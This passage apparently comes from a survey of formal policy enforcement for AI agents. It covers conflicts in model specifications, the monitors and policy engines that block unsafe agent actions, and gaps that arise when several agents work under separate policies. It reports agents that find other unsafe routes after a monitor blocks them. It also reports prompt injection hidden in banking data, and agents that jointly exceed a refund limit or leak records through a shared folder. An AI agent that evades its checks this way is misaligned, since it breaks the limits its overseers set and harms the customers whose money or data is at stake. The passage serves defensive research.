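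Some instructions cannot be translated precisely into a formula. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, contrasts a limit on refunds, which a company can write as a formula, with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers, which somebody has to interpret.

### Conflicts in developers' behaviour specifications

Companies that train language models publish specifications of how the models should behave. These contain many principles, such as being helpful, being honest and avoiding harm, that are too vague for a solver to check as written. Researchers therefore look for conflicts between the principles by testing models.

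Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated scenarios in which a model has to choose between two legitimate values. They tested twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong divergence predicted problems in the model specifications, including principles that contradict each other and ambiguous wording.

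Like MANTRA, the method treats disagreement between independent readings as a sign of a fault in the text. But a scenario on which the models disagree is weaker evidence than a solver's counterexample, because the models may disagree due to differences in their training even when the specification is clear. Someone therefore has to read the relevant principles to confirm the conflict.

Finding no disagreement proves even less, because models with similar training may resolve a contradiction in the same way, and any finite set of scenarios leaves others untested. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable", by contrast, has excluded every case that the formulas describe. But testing works on the text that developers use, so it can reveal ambiguities that translation into formulas would remove. Developers can rank their principles to settle conflicts, as designers do with norms, though the ranking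 also needs interpretation.

### Whether agents can still finish their tasks

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". These figures come from a single study, and other results are better.

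In Yu and colleagues' tests, the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed its tasks more consistently over repeated attempts. The total number of data-changing calls also fell, from 353 to 116. For the retailer, the share of violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, while the number of calls hardly changed.

The source of the rules affects both safety and usefulness. *Sapien* (2026) generates a new policy from each task and shows it to the agent, which helps the agent plan permitted calls. When the engine blocks a call, it reports the failed condition to the agent. A proof about one policy does not cover the next task's policy, so engineers who want the same guarantee have to repeat the check for each new policy.

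Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with Progent, another system that generates a policy for each task. They used banking tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that the agent reads:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| no policy engine | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 different tasks, so the difference in how many the two engines completed could be due to chance. Both engines made errors on one task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file without naming the recipient's account. A policy derived from that request cannot restrict which account is paid, so Progent let some payments go to the attacker. The fixed rules allow payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. They stopped the attacker but also blocked payment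 of the genuine bill, because its account number appeared only in the file.

### Several agents under separate policies

Suppose the shop now has two refund agents, each with its own policy engine. Both engines keep a running total and limit each customer to $200 without approval. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts that the two agents pay to the same customer. An engineer can ask the solver for values that satisfy both local rules and violate the prohibition:

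0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 200, 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 200, a₁ + a₂ > 200

The constraints are satisfiable, for example with a $150 refund from each agent. Each engine then reports full compliance while the customer receives $300. If the engineers lower both limits to $100, the constraints become unsatisfiable and the local rules are sufficient. But neither agent can then refund $150 without approval, even if the other has refunded nothing.

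A shared total avoids this restriction if each engine reserves the amount before it approves the refund. Otherwise, both engines could read a total of zero at the same moment and approve $150 each, which is the same error as two robots entering an empty corridor together.

Data can leak in a similar way. Suppose one agent may read customer records but has no network access, while another may upload files but cannot read the records. Both can use a shared folder. Each policy passes a data-leak check on its own, but the first agent can copy the records into the folder and the second can upload the copy. A single Tether engine for both agents would label the copy as Sensitive and block the upload. With separate engines and labels, the uploading agent's engine might still treat the file as Public.

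OpenShell's proposed maximum policy would help with only some of these cases. If every agent's policy stays within the maximum, so does each individual request. This is enough to enforce a rule such as "no agent may contact this site", but it wouldn't prevent the refunds or the leak, because each request involved is allowed on its own.

QuadSentinel can apply one set of rules to several agents because a central guard observes all their messages and actions. This works when one company controls all the agents, but less well when the agents come from different companies. Sistla and colleagues leave the case of agents that start other agents for future work, and AWS plans to add multi-agent support to Greenlight.

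Dantas and colleagues found no system that formally guarantees the safety of an entire task, even for a single agent. The monitors they reviewed had guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. Tether's proofs cover runs of any length, but they apply to seven prohibitions and not to the completion of a task.

The experimental evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven claims is based on one or two studies in a narrow domain. Dantas and colleagues rank translating requirements and enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.
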